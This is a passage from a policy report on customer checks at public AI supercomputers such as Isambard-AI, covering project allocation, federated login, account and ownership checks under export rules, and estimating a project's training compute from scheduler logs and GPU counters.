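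UKRI's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. The upper limit would run 1,000 GPUs for about 58 days. It is nearly a quarter of the GPU-hours used to train the largest Apertus model on the same type of chip, so at similar efficiency Maya could do a training run of about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far below any of the legal thresholds for large training runs but enough to train a serious language model.

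The call was open to universities, other research organizations, public bodies, charities and companies. An earlier call, DSIT's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), required applicants to be based in the UK for the whole project and required companies to have a number from Companies House, the UK company register. The number confirms that a company is registered in the UK but does not identify its ultimate owner, so a British subsidiary of a Chinese group could have one and still be a restricted-country company under the US export rule.

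Maya must name everyone on her team who will use the machine. She also uploads a form with questions about her organization, its subsidy history and "trusted research and innovation". UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation principles and expectations* defines this as protecting intellectual property, sensitive research, people and infrastructure from theft, misuse and exploitation. According to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the principles set out the due diligence UKRI expects on both British and foreign collaborators. A question about collaborators could reveal a foreign company behind a university project.

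Companies have to provide financial figures that universities do not. If Owen's firm applied by itself for an industrial research project, it would have to list the project's costs. The awarded compute could make up at most 70% of them, and the firm would have to fund the rest. UKRI collects these figures to comply with subsidy law, but they also give it some idea of how the company can afford the project.

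The order of the checks can vary. Under UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, fellows fill in "compliance forms" after they win the fellowship, alongside their formal request for compute. For ordinary research grants, UKRI's *Terms and conditions of fEC grants* require compliance with sanctions, export controls and the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, under which some foreign researchers need government clearance to work on sensitive subjects. An award of machine time provides no money and has its own terms, so these grant rules may not apply to it exactly as written.

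### Who judges the application

UKRI first checks that Maya is eligible and that her project fits the call. Other applicants then review the proposal. Each receives up to five proposals from a different pool, so reviewers cannot improve their own chances by marking down a rival. They consider the project's ambition, fit with the call, need for more compute and ethical risks, as well as the team's experience with GPUs. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery when there is not enough computing time for everyone. UKRI and the department make the final decision.

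Researchers who train models can probably tell whether 1.4 million GPU-hours is a sensible request for the work Maya describes, so peer review is a better test of the stated purpose than a bill or a sales contract. But the reviewers do not score the answers about her organization and its partners. Officials have to check those, and UKRI does not publish how much they verify independently of what the applicant tells them.

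For an earlier call, the Innovator route, UKRI also tested projects after the award. A team without experience on a smaller AIRR project had to treat the first month as a trial, and UKRI held back part of the team's GPU-hours until it showed that its plan worked. The trial tested feasibility, but it would also let officials compare a project's early activity with its application before releasing most of the compute.

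### What users agree to

Maya, Ravi and Owen must each accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* when they first log in, and the portal records the date. If the terms change, users must accept them again before they can continue, according to BriCS's *Policies*.

The contract is with the user's institution, and whoever clicks "accept" warrants that they have authority to sign on the institution's behalf. This is odd for Ravi, since a doctoral student seldom has authority to commit a university. The award letter may bind the university separately, but the click is weak evidence that anyone in charge has agreed.

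The institution also guarantees the accuracy of its answers in any due diligence assessment. It takes responsibility for compliance with US and UK export controls, including for the people who get access, and may send or receive data only from approved locations. A false answer would be a breach of contract, but that helps only after the event. The facility may still be relying on someone who has a reason to lie, like a bank that accepts a company's own statement about its owners. It is also unclear how much these promises would help under the US export rule of November 2026, which concerns the data center's own customer checks.

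Under the terms, use by nationals of certain countries "is controlled by special regulations". The University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, affiliations, project roles, identifiers and IP addresses among the details BriCS may hold, but not nationality, date of birth or passport number. DSIT's *AI for Science priority research call for compute privacy notice* mentions only names, email addresses and job details. Unless a separate compliance form collects nationality, the facility would have trouble enforcing a rule that depends on it.

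An IP address gives some indication of where a user is. BriCS warns that people may be unable to connect from outside the UK for compliance and technical reasons. Ravi might therefore be unable to log in if he visited his family abroad, but a user abroad who routed her connection through a British computer might appear to be in the UK.

The rules on companies are inconsistent. The Access Terms forbid any commercial use and require projects to be UKRI grant awards unless Bristol agrees otherwise in writing. But UKRI's 2026 call accepted companies and listed the early-stage development of AI products as eligible work. The ban comes from the government's funding conditions for the machine, which are reproduced in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*. These conditions are old and refer to the AI Security Institute by an earlier name, the Frontier Model Taskforce. A facility that wanted to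 check a customer's activity against the permitted purpose would first have to settle which rule applied.

Schedule 1 also contains a stronger duty, which requires Bristol to investigate its partners in building and running the machine before working with them and again when the people or organizations involved change. The schedule expressly excludes users' research projects, so it does not require Bristol to investigate Owen's employer.

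### From an invitation to a session on the machine

Once UKRI approves the project, an allocator creates it in the portal, sets its resources and authorizes Maya as principal investigator. She then receives an invitation. Alam and colleagues designed registration so that permission comes first. A researcher with a valid university account but no project can register with MyAccessID but not with Isambard. According to BriCS's *Setup*, this person would see the message "You are not authorised to connect."

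Maya can now add Ravi by entering his email address. He must log in with that exact address, and he cannot invite anyone himself. BriCS says that, "for compliance reasons", it cannot add people to a project for her. This makes a named person responsible for each new member.

It also gives Maya a lot of power. BriCS says most additions go through automatically and a few need human review, which should take no more than 72 hours, but it does not explain what triggers a review. So if Maya adds a colleague six months into the project, UKRI's original checks may have little bearing on him. The Access Terms allow accounts only for employees of institutions named on the award. Enforcing that rule would limit her choice, but read literally, it would also exclude the many doctoral students who are not employees.

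Ravi next picks a permanent username. To open a terminal session on Isambard-AI, he runs a small program called Clifton on his laptop, and the following steps take place:

1. Clifton takes the public half of Ravi's SSH key pair and opens a login page in his browser.
2. The identity broker, BriCS's central login service, sends him to MyAccessID and his university to authenticate.
3. The broker consults the project portal. If Ravi belongs to an active project, the portal confirms his access and the broker receives a list of his accounts on the machine.
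4. BriCS's certificate authority signs Ravi's public key together with this list, producing a certificate that is valid for a short time.
5. Ravi connects through a gateway computer, which passes him on to the supercomputer.

The second step establishes Ravi's identity as his university knows it, and the third checks whether he may currently use the machine. According to slides by Alam and colleagues, BriCS does not want to store users' passwords, so it keeps only lists of what each user may access. When the certificate expires, Ravi must repeat the process, and the portal checks his project again.

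Users who work in a browser go through the same checks. If Ravi opens a Jupyter notebook, a web page for writing and running code, the broker authenticates him and checks with the portal whether he may use the service. It then sends the notebook service a temporary token instead of a certificate.

### A separate account for each project

Suppose Ravi also works on a protein project led by another professor. Isambard-AI gives him a second Unix account for it, with a different username. Each time he connects, he logs in to one of the two accounts, and any job he submits runs under that account. The job record therefore identifies both Ravi and the project.

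With separate accounts, Ravi's files and running programs belong to a project account from the start, and BriCS can close one project's account without affecting the other. On a machine where he had one account for everything, he might select a project to charge when he submitted each job. Someone who later found a model in his files would then have to work out from the job records which project had produced it.

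The account name doesn't prove that the work belongs to the project. Ravi could train Maya's language model while logged in to his protein account, and the records would attribute the compute to protein research. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids this, along with sharing accounts. BriCS may report a breach to the principal investigator or the body that awarded the time, but someone first has to notice that the work doesn't match the project.

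BriCS sends profile and accounting information to the allocators, the funders and users' home organizations. If Ravi has several accounts, the portal's records can link them. The Data Privacy Policy lets BriCS keep user, project and accounting records until two years after the service closes, and other system logs for up to five years after collection. An investigator might therefore still be able to learn who used a project's compute after BriCS has deleted the more detailed logs of that use.

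### Companies and government bodies outside the federation

Owen's employer does not belong to MyAccessID, so he cannot log in the way Ravi does. For people like him, Alam and colleagues set up an "identity provider of last resort", a separate login service that BriCS runs on Amazon's cloud. Once Owen joins an active project, BriCS creates an account for him, which may take up to three working days. The service also covers academics whose universities do not yet support the Research and Scholarship category.

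Owen still has to pass the authorization check, because BriCS requires Maya to add him to a project before he can use this route. But BriCS has less evidence about him than about Ravi. Ravi's university vouches for him, while BriCS may know Owen only through an email address that Maya supplied. BriCS's setup instructions do not mention showing an identity document. By contrast, when Alam and colleagues register one of the machine's roughly 20 administrators, at least one person confirms the administrator's identity, and the administrator must use a hardware key.

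A weak check is awkward here because ownership matters most for companies, and a university can trace its own student more easily than an outside engineer. BriCS could reduce the problem by accepting more employers' own login systems, as it already does for the AI Security Institute, which relied on the last-resort service in 2024, and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. But setting up such a connection for every start-up with two or three users would be a lot of work.

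### Removing access and cutting off a user

Ravi can lose access in several ways. If he leaves Leeds and the university closes his account, he can no longer authenticate to get a new certificate. Maya can also remove him from the project. When the project ends, BriCS revokes the whole team's access and takes its members off the authorization list, but keeps their records.

Owen's case is less secure because BriCS issued his login. If he changes jobs, his old employer has no university-style account to close, so he could keep his access until the project ended unless Maya or the company told BriCS that he had left. AIRR projects are fairly short (6 or 12 months under the 2026 open access call), which limits the delay.

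None of these steps necessarily disconnects a user who already has a valid certificate. For urgent cases, Isambard-AI has the "kill switch". All users' SSH connections pass through the gateway computers, so someone outside the Isambard team can cut off and block a flagged user there, or shut the gateways down to block everyone. The web services have a similar switch. NCC Group, a commercial security company, monitors the machine's logs around the clock for signs of attack.

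BriCS would also have to cancel any jobs Ravi had already submitted. The Access Terms allow it to halt any program if necessary to protect the system, other users' work or its own legitimate interests. It can also suspend users who seem to be breaking the terms. These powers are similar to those Heim and colleagues want compute providers to have, except that Bristol gets them by contract and has no legal duty to use them.

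### Weaknesses the designers report

Alam and colleagues consider their design's dependence on a federation of research institutions a shortcoming. MyAccessID is widely used in research, but the last-resort service is not part of any federation, so the identities it issues cannot be used at other facilities. They call for international agreement on how much trust a facility can place in an identity. Until then, each center that serves companies has to create its own accounts and decide what evidence to require.

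They also found that the system's separate security zones could confuse people and would become harder to manage as users and services were added. When they wrote in 2024, only the first 168 chips of Isambard-AI were running, and their largest reported test of the notebook service had 45 simultaneous users. The application portal had 2,000 users by February 2026, which suggests that the approach can grow, although Alam does not say how many were active on the machine at the same time.

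Another weakness is that encryption is less common in the fast networks and shared storage inside supercomputers than in the login process, which is encrypted throughout. This is partly because encryption can slow those systems down. The weakness matters more for protecting a customer's model from theft than for identifying the customer. Alam and colleagues were still working on encryption and on separating users within the machine.

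### LUMI and the United States

LUMI, the European supercomputer in Finland, used MyAccessID before Isambard-AI did, through the Nordic allocation system Puhuri, so the login is much the same. The customer check differs because EuroHPC approves projects from many countries for machines in several of them. The people who review an applicant may therefore work under different laws from the people who run the computer, whereas in the UK both answer to the same government.

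In the United States, separate institutions run the machines in the ACCESS program. Users must follow both ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies across the program, and the policies of each resource provider. A user who breaches them can lose access to both the program and the provider's resources. By accepting the ACCESS policy online, users acknowledge these responsibilities as their own, whereas Bristol's terms are meant to bind the user's institution. The British approach would give a government a clearer starting point for holding an organization responsible for a training run, provided that the person who clicked "accept" had the authority to bind it.

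A NERSC user who leaves her job still has a local password after her employer's login stops working, but a university researcher on Isambard-AI has no equivalent.

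## What a federation can supply to a customer check and what it lacks

The staff of a facility like Isambard-AI learn a good deal about their users from a university login and a project application, but the customer file that Egan and Heim want compute providers to keep would contain more. The table compares the main contents of such a file with what a facility receives if it uses MyAccessID for logins and reviews each project before granting machine time.

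| Item in the customer file | Where a facility gets it | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Login | Date of birth, nationality and the number of an identity document |
| Employer | Login, if the university releases it | Any other employer, and proof that the person still works there |
| Legal entity | Project application | Partner organizations that the applicant does not mention |
| Beneficial owner | Missing | The people who own or control a company that takes part |
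| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Missing | The chain of ownership above a locally registered company |
| Sanctions screening | Missing | A search of the lists, and enough detail to tell namesakes apart |
| Purpose | Project application | Evidence that the jobs match the plan |
| Source of funds | Project application, in part | The origin of a company's share of the money |
| Later changes | Login, in part | New owners, new funders and new plans for the model |

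"Missing" here means that neither the login nor the application normally supplies the item. A funder may ask for more, as UKRI does, so officials may know more about some projects than the table shows.

These gaps matter mainly when a company pays for the work, joins a project or applies on its own. They matter less for universities. A public university has no shareholders and a well-known location, so a facility could fill in the rows on ownership once and rarely revisit them.

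### The person who logs in and the organization that benefits

A university can vouch for a user because it hired or enrolled her. It usually does not know what she is about to run, and the login process gives it no reason to find out.

A customer check has to establish who the computation is for. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), an article by the law firm Torres Trade Law, distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever "ultimately benefits from the computing activity". When a developer rents chips from a commercial cloud for its own model, the customer and the beneficiary are the same company. In a research project, a university may hold the award while a doctoral student logs in and an outside company takes the finished model. MyAccessID's messages cover the student and her university but have no field for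 the company.

Stricter identity checks would not close this gap. If the university had verified the student's passport to the highest REFEDS level, the facility would be more certain who she was but would know no more about the company. Likewise, a file listing every director's home address would not show which engineer started a job. The project record is the natural place to combine the two kinds of information, because it already lists the people who may use the machine and could also list the organizations that pay for the work or receive its results.

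### Two projects put through the same check

Suppose Nadia, a computer scientist at a Dutch university, wants to train a speech model on a European supercomputer. A Swedish hearing-aid company pays half the project's salaries and will in return receive the model six months before she publishes it.

Nadia's university confirms her name and that she is on its staff. In her application, she names the university as the legal entity, explains the purpose and, if the form asks about funders, mentions the company. The university has no owners, and neither its name nor hers is on a sanctions list. She would pass a check limited to the account holder.

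A fuller check would also examine the company, because it gets the model first. Its two Swedish founders own all the shares and run the business from Stockholm, so the project passes this check too.

Four months later, a group headquartered in Shenzhen buys the company. Nadia's login still works and her jobs look the same, but she is now training a model for a restricted-country company. If the project can use 758 or more H100 chips, the November export rule may require a license. MyAccessID has no information about the sale. Nadia may have read about it, and the university's contracts office may have received a notice. The facility would learn of it only if its terms required Nadia or the university to report the change, or if the company's check came due for renewal.

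How serious the sale is depends on what the company gets for its money. If it were getting only a line in the acknowledgements, its new owner would hardly matter to the facility. For this project, the funding agreement is therefore more useful than Nadia's passport.

Suppose a British start-up with eight employees applies for compute time on its own. Its engineer, Marek, has no university account, so he logs in through an emailed link, one of the options MyAccessID UK suggests. This login shows only that he controls a mailbox, so the facility has to take the company's word that he works there. The application gives a company number and a purpose.

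A holding company in Singapore owns all the start-up's shares. The founder, who lives in Singapore, owns 55% of the holding company. Two Chinese companies on the US Entity List own 30% and 15%, and a shareholder agreement lets them appoint three of the holding company's five directors.

Whether the start-up passes depends on how the facility defines ownership. Under the 25% rule that US banks use, the founder is a beneficial owner. So is anyone who holds at least five-sixths of the larger Chinese company, because five-sixths of its 30% stake is 25%. If that company has many small shareholders, a bank would list the founder and one person who runs the start-up, and could miss the Chinese companies.

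The facility could instead borrow the test in the US Affiliates Rule, which would extend export restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the stakes of different listed parties, including those held through intermediate companies, so stakes of 30% and 20% together reach its 50% threshold. The two Chinese companies together hold only 45%. Their power to appoint most of the board makes no difference because the rule counts only ownership, though such ties may still justify a closer look. The rule is also suspended, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects with the trade truce between the United States and China.

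The start-up also passes a test based on the ultimate parent's headquarters, if the holding company really runs its business from Singapore. It has trouble only when someone asks who *controls* it, which a data center's records should show under the November rule, according to the National Law Review. A facility that collected only ownership percentages would admit the start-up, while one that asked who appoints the directors would investigate further. If the founder later sold another 5% to either Chinese company, the two companies' combined stake would reach 50%, but Marek's next login would not show the change.

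### Front companies and intermediaries

The invented start-up would have answered honestly if the facility had asked the right question. A company set up to hide its backers would not, so the facility would have to rely on public records.

The investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, illustrates what such records contain. US authorities suspect that it helped Chinese companies access restricted Nvidia chips. They have investigated it since 2024 but have disclosed no charges and established no wrongdoing, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Megaspeed says it takes US export law extremely seriously and has hired an American law firm to verify its compliance.

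A check on Megaspeed and its registered owner would have led back to Singapore at each step. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s alleged links to Chinese spy*, a Reuters report, says that another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. Both companies' filings list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens. An investigator would have needed Megaspeed's history to find a connection with China. According to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Megaspeed began in 2015 under another name, as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and a Chinese executive was one of its directors until November 2023. She apparently continued to run it after that, because US officials interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, but a search of the current directors would have missed her.

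For most of this time, checking the company's name against official lists would not have flagged it. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List in November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. A data center that checked only the official lists could have accepted Megaspeed for another 17 months.

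Megaspeed's assets also rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* reports that AFP journalists visited the company's Singapore office and found locked doors and no staff. They also traced a company called MSFusion, which belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands. MSFusion shares a director with Megaspeed, and a company secretary and registered address with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, but it denies any "equity relationship" with the group. None of this proves much, because small companies often use the same firm for their paperwork and sudden growth is common among honest AI businesses. Still, these are reasons for a provider to ask more questions, and a login would not have revealed any of them.

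Even complete ownership records would not identify Megaspeed's customers. Megaspeed rents out computing power, so other organizations decide what to run on its chips. A data center with such a tenant has to find out who the tenant's customers are, and some of them may be resellers too. Egan and Heim would have providers look into onward renters "where relevant". This is always relevant for a reseller, because the reseller itself may not train anything. Egan and Heim also suggest in a footnote that officials could search the dark web for people secretly reselling large amounts of compute.

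A public facility can avoid part of this problem by banning resale, which a commercial cloud may not want to do. It is more exposed to a genuine researcher or start-up that trains a model for somebody else. The customer file would omit a private promise to hand over the model, even though every person and organization in the file could be real.

### A possible design

No facility is known to operate a system that fills all these gaps. The proposal below combines federated login with separate checks on organizations.

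A specialist office would check each organization once on behalf of all facilities. A national research funder could run the office or approve private firms to do the checks. For a company, the office would identify the legal entity, its beneficial owners, anyone who can appoint its directors, the headquarters of its ultimate parent and the source of its funds. It would also screen the names against sanctions lists. Egan and Heim expect companies to have most of this information ready because their banks already ask for it. They also think the checks could draw on the financial sector's compliance staff. Public universities would need only a short check.

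The office would then issue a credential, a digitally signed statement of the result. It might contain the company's registration number, the date and depth of the check, an expiry date and a statement that no one in a restricted country owns or controls the company. The facility would verify the signature with the office's public key, much as MyAccessID verifies a university's assertion. The shareholder register and the directors' home addresses would stay with the office because the facility would not need them, so a thief would have fewer places to steal them from. Tom and colleagues make a similar point about passwords and count repeated document checks among the burdens on users of new facilities.

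The project record would connect the credential to the login. In her application, Nadia would name every organization that pays for the project or will receive the model early, and each company among them would need a valid credential. The portal could check these credentials whenever it confirms a user's project at login, and alert staff if one had expired.

A credential needs an expiry date because ownership changes. One year would be reasonable for most companies, but they would have to report a sale or a new controlling shareholder sooner so that the office could withdraw the credential early. Alam's planned workflow for sensitive data already includes periodic reviews, so the idea is not new to these facilities. Staff would still have to decide what to do with a job that was already running.

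For individuals, the EU's planned digital identity wallet could provide the signed proof of identity that Marek lacks, but the office would still have to check who owns his employer. In Britain, MyAccessID UK describes any role for the government's One Login service or other national electronic IDs as "exploratory".

If the office made a mistake, it would affect every facility that trusted the office, so a front company that deceived it once could use the credential at all of them. Private checkers might compete for customers by being lenient, so someone would have to audit them. The system might also attract few organizations, as has happened with the REFEDS assurance levels. A funder could prevent this by making the credential a condition of large awards.

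Small projects should not need a full organizational check. Egan and Heim suggest light checks on all cloud customers and thorough ones above a compute threshold. A facility could do the same. It could accept a login and a project application from a student who needs a few chips for a week, and require the full check for a project that can use hundreds of chips or has promised its model to a company. Applicants might then split a large project to stay below the limit, so the facility would have to count related projects together.

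### Correcting mistakes

A wrong result could shut a researcher or company out of every participating facility at once, so the system would need a way to appeal. Such disputes arise over the Entity List, to which the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, in November. According to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says it has never diverted restricted chips. The listing does not prove that anyone committed a crime, but US officials will generally refuse licenses to export to Apex.

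US export law provides one model for an appeal. The Affiliates Rule (BIS, 2025) allowed an unlisted foreign company that was restricted because of its owners to request a change to the relevant list entry.

For a research project, the speed of an appeal would matter as much as the right to one. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) says that BIS has its longest licensing backlog in more than 30 years. British AI projects last 6 or 12 months, so a researcher could win an appeal after her allocation had run out. The office should have to decide within a few weeks, and someone not involved in the original check should hear the case. Until then, the facility could release a small part of the compute, as UKRI did for inexperienced teams on its Innovator route.

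Applicants would also need to know why they had failed. Explaining a failure is easy if the office misread a share register, but harder if the decision relies on intelligence that a government will not disclose. An independent reviewer with access to the secret material would partly solve this, but applicants would still have to argue against evidence they could not see.

### Research security, nationality and small institutions

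Supporters of closer checks have good reasons for including universities. A project member can copy a finished model out of the facility in minutes, and nobody can take it back. Academic status does not guarantee independence from a government, as the Shenzhen University case suggests. Parker Poe advises healthcare companies to examine who owns their academic partners because of the "heavy presence" of institutions linked to the Chinese government on the Entity List. A government can also pressure its citizens abroad or their families at home.

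Screening people by nationality would exclude many people for each one it rightly stopped, because most foreign researchers have no role in their government's military or intelligence work. It would also be easy to defeat, because a company that wants to hide its backers can hire someone with a suitable passport. Both of Megaspeed's registered officers are Singapore citizens, so they would have passed a test meant to exclude Chinese nationals.

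US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both parties are in the same laboratory. Parker Poe expects universities to take the Affiliates Rule into account when they review such releases. A facility that has to review them would need to ask users for their nationality, which MyAccessID does not supply. It could ask only on projects that the law covers and explain why it needs the answer. For other projects, collecting passport details would create a privacy risk with little benefit.

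Screening by employer is more relevant to a customer check, since an employer may direct the work and keep the results. It can still be unfair to someone who has left a listed institution, or who works in a department with no connection to the reason for the listing. Egan and Heim's warning sign covers only current affiliations, so it does not flag people who have left. A facility should treat a current affiliation as a reason to ask about the project, and refuse access only if the answers or the law require it.

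The cost would fall most heavily on small institutions. A large university has lawyers and export-control staff who can explain a complicated funding agreement, while a small college or a start-up may have to hire someone for a single application. Parker Poe warns that no commercial screening tool can yet add up ownership by parties on different US lists, and that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prevent some organizations from obtaining the ownership data. Parker Poe sells advice on these problems and so has some incentive to stress them, but an honest applicant could clearly be unable to answer questions about ownership.

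A facility may prefer large, familiar universities to small companies and colleges whose files take longer to complete, because gaps in its customer records could delay delivery of its next chips under the November export rule. That preference would defeat one purpose of public AI supercomputers, which is to serve users who cannot afford commercial clouds. If the government wants the checks for national security, it has a good reason to pay for them and to let the checking office help small applicants collect their documents. A reusable credential would save work for applicants that apply several times, but not for a college that applies only once.

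## From job records to a customer's total compute

A customer file can establish who is behind a project. To find out how much computing the project has done, a facility needs its scheduler's log, which contains an entry for every job. Many research supercomputers use Slurm, an open-source scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD.

### What the scheduler records

Suppose Ravi, the doctoral student on Maya's materials-science project, runs a training job on 1,024 chips for a day. With invented values, the main parts of the job's record might look like this:

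| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Job ID | 481516 | The job's number on this machine |
| SLUID | s7KQ2M9X | A code for this particular run of the job |
| Account | mat-llm | The project that pays |
| User | ravi.mat-llm | Ravi's login for this project |
| Job name | pretrain-07 | A label Ravi chose |
| Nodes | 256 | Computers used, with four chips each |
| Allocated resources | 1,024 GPUs | Chips the job held |
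| Start | 5 October 2026, 18:00 | |
| End | 6 October 2026, 18:00 | |
| State | TIMEOUT | The job reached its time limit |
| Restarts | 0 | Times Slurm restarted the job |

The fields come from *sacct*, SchedMD's manual for the command that retrieves these records. An "account" in Slurm is the budget a job draws on, which here is Maya's project. Most jobs in a chain like the one that trained Apertus would be expected to end in the TIMEOUT state, so it does not mean that anything went wrong. Other states include COMPLETED, CANCELLED, FAILED and NODE_FAIL (a computer broke down).

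These records are easy to add up incorrectly. Suppose a computer fails after 20 hours, Slurm puts Ravi's job back in the queue, and the job then runs for its full 24 hours. Slurm records both runs, but by default the command shows only the latest one for each job ID, so the total would omit 20,480 GPU-hours from the first run. Slurm also stores one entry for the whole job and another for each program launched inside it. These entries describe the same chips, so only the entry for the whole job should be counted.

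The number of chips can be missing too. If a facility configures its GPUs with the "no_consume" option, the record shows zero GPUs. Staff must then work out the number from the list of computers the job used.

### How long the records last

Slurm never deletes job records unless a facility configures it to, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the accounting database. A facility can choose to keep the records for only months, days or hours, and can keep usage totals for longer than the individual records. Once only the totals remain, an investigator could learn that Maya's project used a million GPU-hours but not whether they went into one long training run or hundreds of small experiments.

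These are the software's defaults, and facilities set their own limits, such as BriCS's two years after the service closes. Senator (2023), in a request to SchedMD titled *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed*, describes a site that has to keep its job history indefinitely but needs users' job scripts and settings for only two to four weeks, or up to eight for some projects. Slurm 26.05 added options to delete these files separately, according to Ole's message to other administrators, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. A facility may therefore still have a record of how many chips a job used long after it has deleted the script that might have shown why.

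### What measurements from the chips add

Ravi's record shows that he held 1,024 chips for a day, but not how heavily he used them. Counters built into the chips measure this. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for the company's monitoring software, describes counters for memory traffic, data passing between chips, and the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. By default, the software takes a reading every second. Each reading is an average and does not identify the program or line of code responsible for the activity.

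Chip counters do not identify the user either. To connect a reading with Ravi, the facility has to look up which job was assigned that chip at that moment. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) used chip counters in this way to describe individual jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at NERSC in California.

Some readings will be missing because NVIDIA's developer tools need the same counters as the monitoring software. Staff may have to pause the monitoring software while someone uses these tools, and it then returns blank values. Treating the blanks as zeros would make a busy chip look idle.

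*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, from the readings. The method multiplies the fraction of time the tensor cores are active by the chip's current clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the tensor cores are active half the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilization is 40%. The method leaves out the chip's other arithmetic units, but these do very little of the computation in AI training.

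In controlled tests, the method came within about two percentage points of the true figure, after a correction for the extra operations a chip performs when a matrix does not divide evenly into blocks. Agreement was weaker across 608 real training jobs, where the method's results had a correlation of 0.78 with the utilization reported by the training software. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 chips, it reported 54% utilization while the counters measured 26%, because its formula did not suit the model's design. A provider that accepted the customer's figure would have doubled its estimate of the compute used. The customer need not have been dishonest, since Pedersen and colleagues attribute such errors to formulas that were not updated for new kinds of model.

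Facilities have a practical reason not to keep every reading. A machine with 5,448 chips, each read once per second, produces about 470 million readings a day for a single counter. A facility that might need to reconstruct a training run years later could store each job's average utilization with the scheduler's record, which would take almost no space, and delete the individual readings.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

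The estimate multiplies four numbers:

**FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization**

The scheduler provides the number of chips and the time. The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications, and is 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization comes from the counters or, if nobody kept the readings, from an assumption. For Ravi's job, with 40% utilization, the calculation is:

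1,024 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A provider that doesn't know the utilization can still calculate an upper limit by assuming 100%, which gives about 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the same job. Heim and Egan propose using billing records in this way to find the maximum FLOP available to each customer. Heim and colleagues distinguish this "theoretical" compute budget, based on the hardware a customer could use, from an "empirical" one based on measurements. They suggest using the theoretical budget to find the few customers large enough to matter and the empirical budget to get a more accurate total.

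The Apertus project published enough figures to test the formula. Training its largest model took about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 32% if the chips had the H100's peak 16-bit speed. Someone who assumed 40% would have overestimated the run's compute by about a quarter.

The result also depends on which hours go into the formula. The Apertus team put the realistic requirement at 8.8 million GPU-hours, including overheads. At 40% utilization, that would come to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the actual run was below it.

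### Idle chips, number precision and failed runs

Part of this gap comes from idle chips. The scheduler counts a chip as used once a job receives it, even if the chip is waiting for data or the user is debugging. Pedersen and colleagues found that average utilization across a collection of large internal GPU clusters was about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. Assuming 40% utilization for those clusters would have doubled the estimate of the compute they performed. Capacity that a customer has reserved but not used is a separate problem, because it may appear on the bill but not in any job record.

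An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a facility that assumed 16-bit training would count only about half the operations of an 8-bit run. The utilization method would not correct this error, because it measures how busy the tensor cores are regardless of the size of the numbers. To learn the precision, the facility would have to ask the customer or use more specialized measurements.

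Published speeds for whole machines can make this error worse. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give Isambard-AI's speed as over 21 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 8 bits and about 0.25 × 10^18 at 64 bits. Its 5,448 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 5.4 × 10^18. At 40% utilization, the machine would appear to reach 10^25 FLOP in 14 days using the 8-bit figure, 54 days using the 16-bit peak and more than three years using the 64-bit figure. The 8-bit figure is almost four times the 16-bit one, rather than twice, apparently because it uses Nvidia's rating for a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications, a speedup that ordinary training does not get.

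The work lost when a job fails belongs in the customer's total compute, because the chips still did it, but arguably not in the size of the training run. Suppose Ravi's program saves its state every two hours and a computer breaks down after 19½ hours. The next job starts from the state saved at 18 hours, so the last hour and a half contributed nothing to the finished model. Leaving out every job marked as failed would be a larger mistake, because it would also discard the 18 useful hours.

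An estimate based on chip-hours and an assumed utilization can easily be wrong by a factor of two. That is accurate enough to distinguish a project at 10^23 FLOP from one at 10^25, which is mostly what a provider needs if few customers are near the threshold. To tell whether a customer is at 90% or 110% of a legal limit, the provider would need measured utilization and the number format, and the law would have to specify whether repeated work counts.

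### A whole machine and a 758-chip share

The same formula gives the time a customer would need to reach the legal thresholds. The table compares a customer that has all 5,448 chips of a machine like Isambard-AI with one that has 758 H100s, the smallest number above the export rule's limit. Both achieve 40% utilization at 16 bits.

| | 5,448 chips | 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per day | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
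| Time to match the largest Apertus model | 36 days | 260 days |
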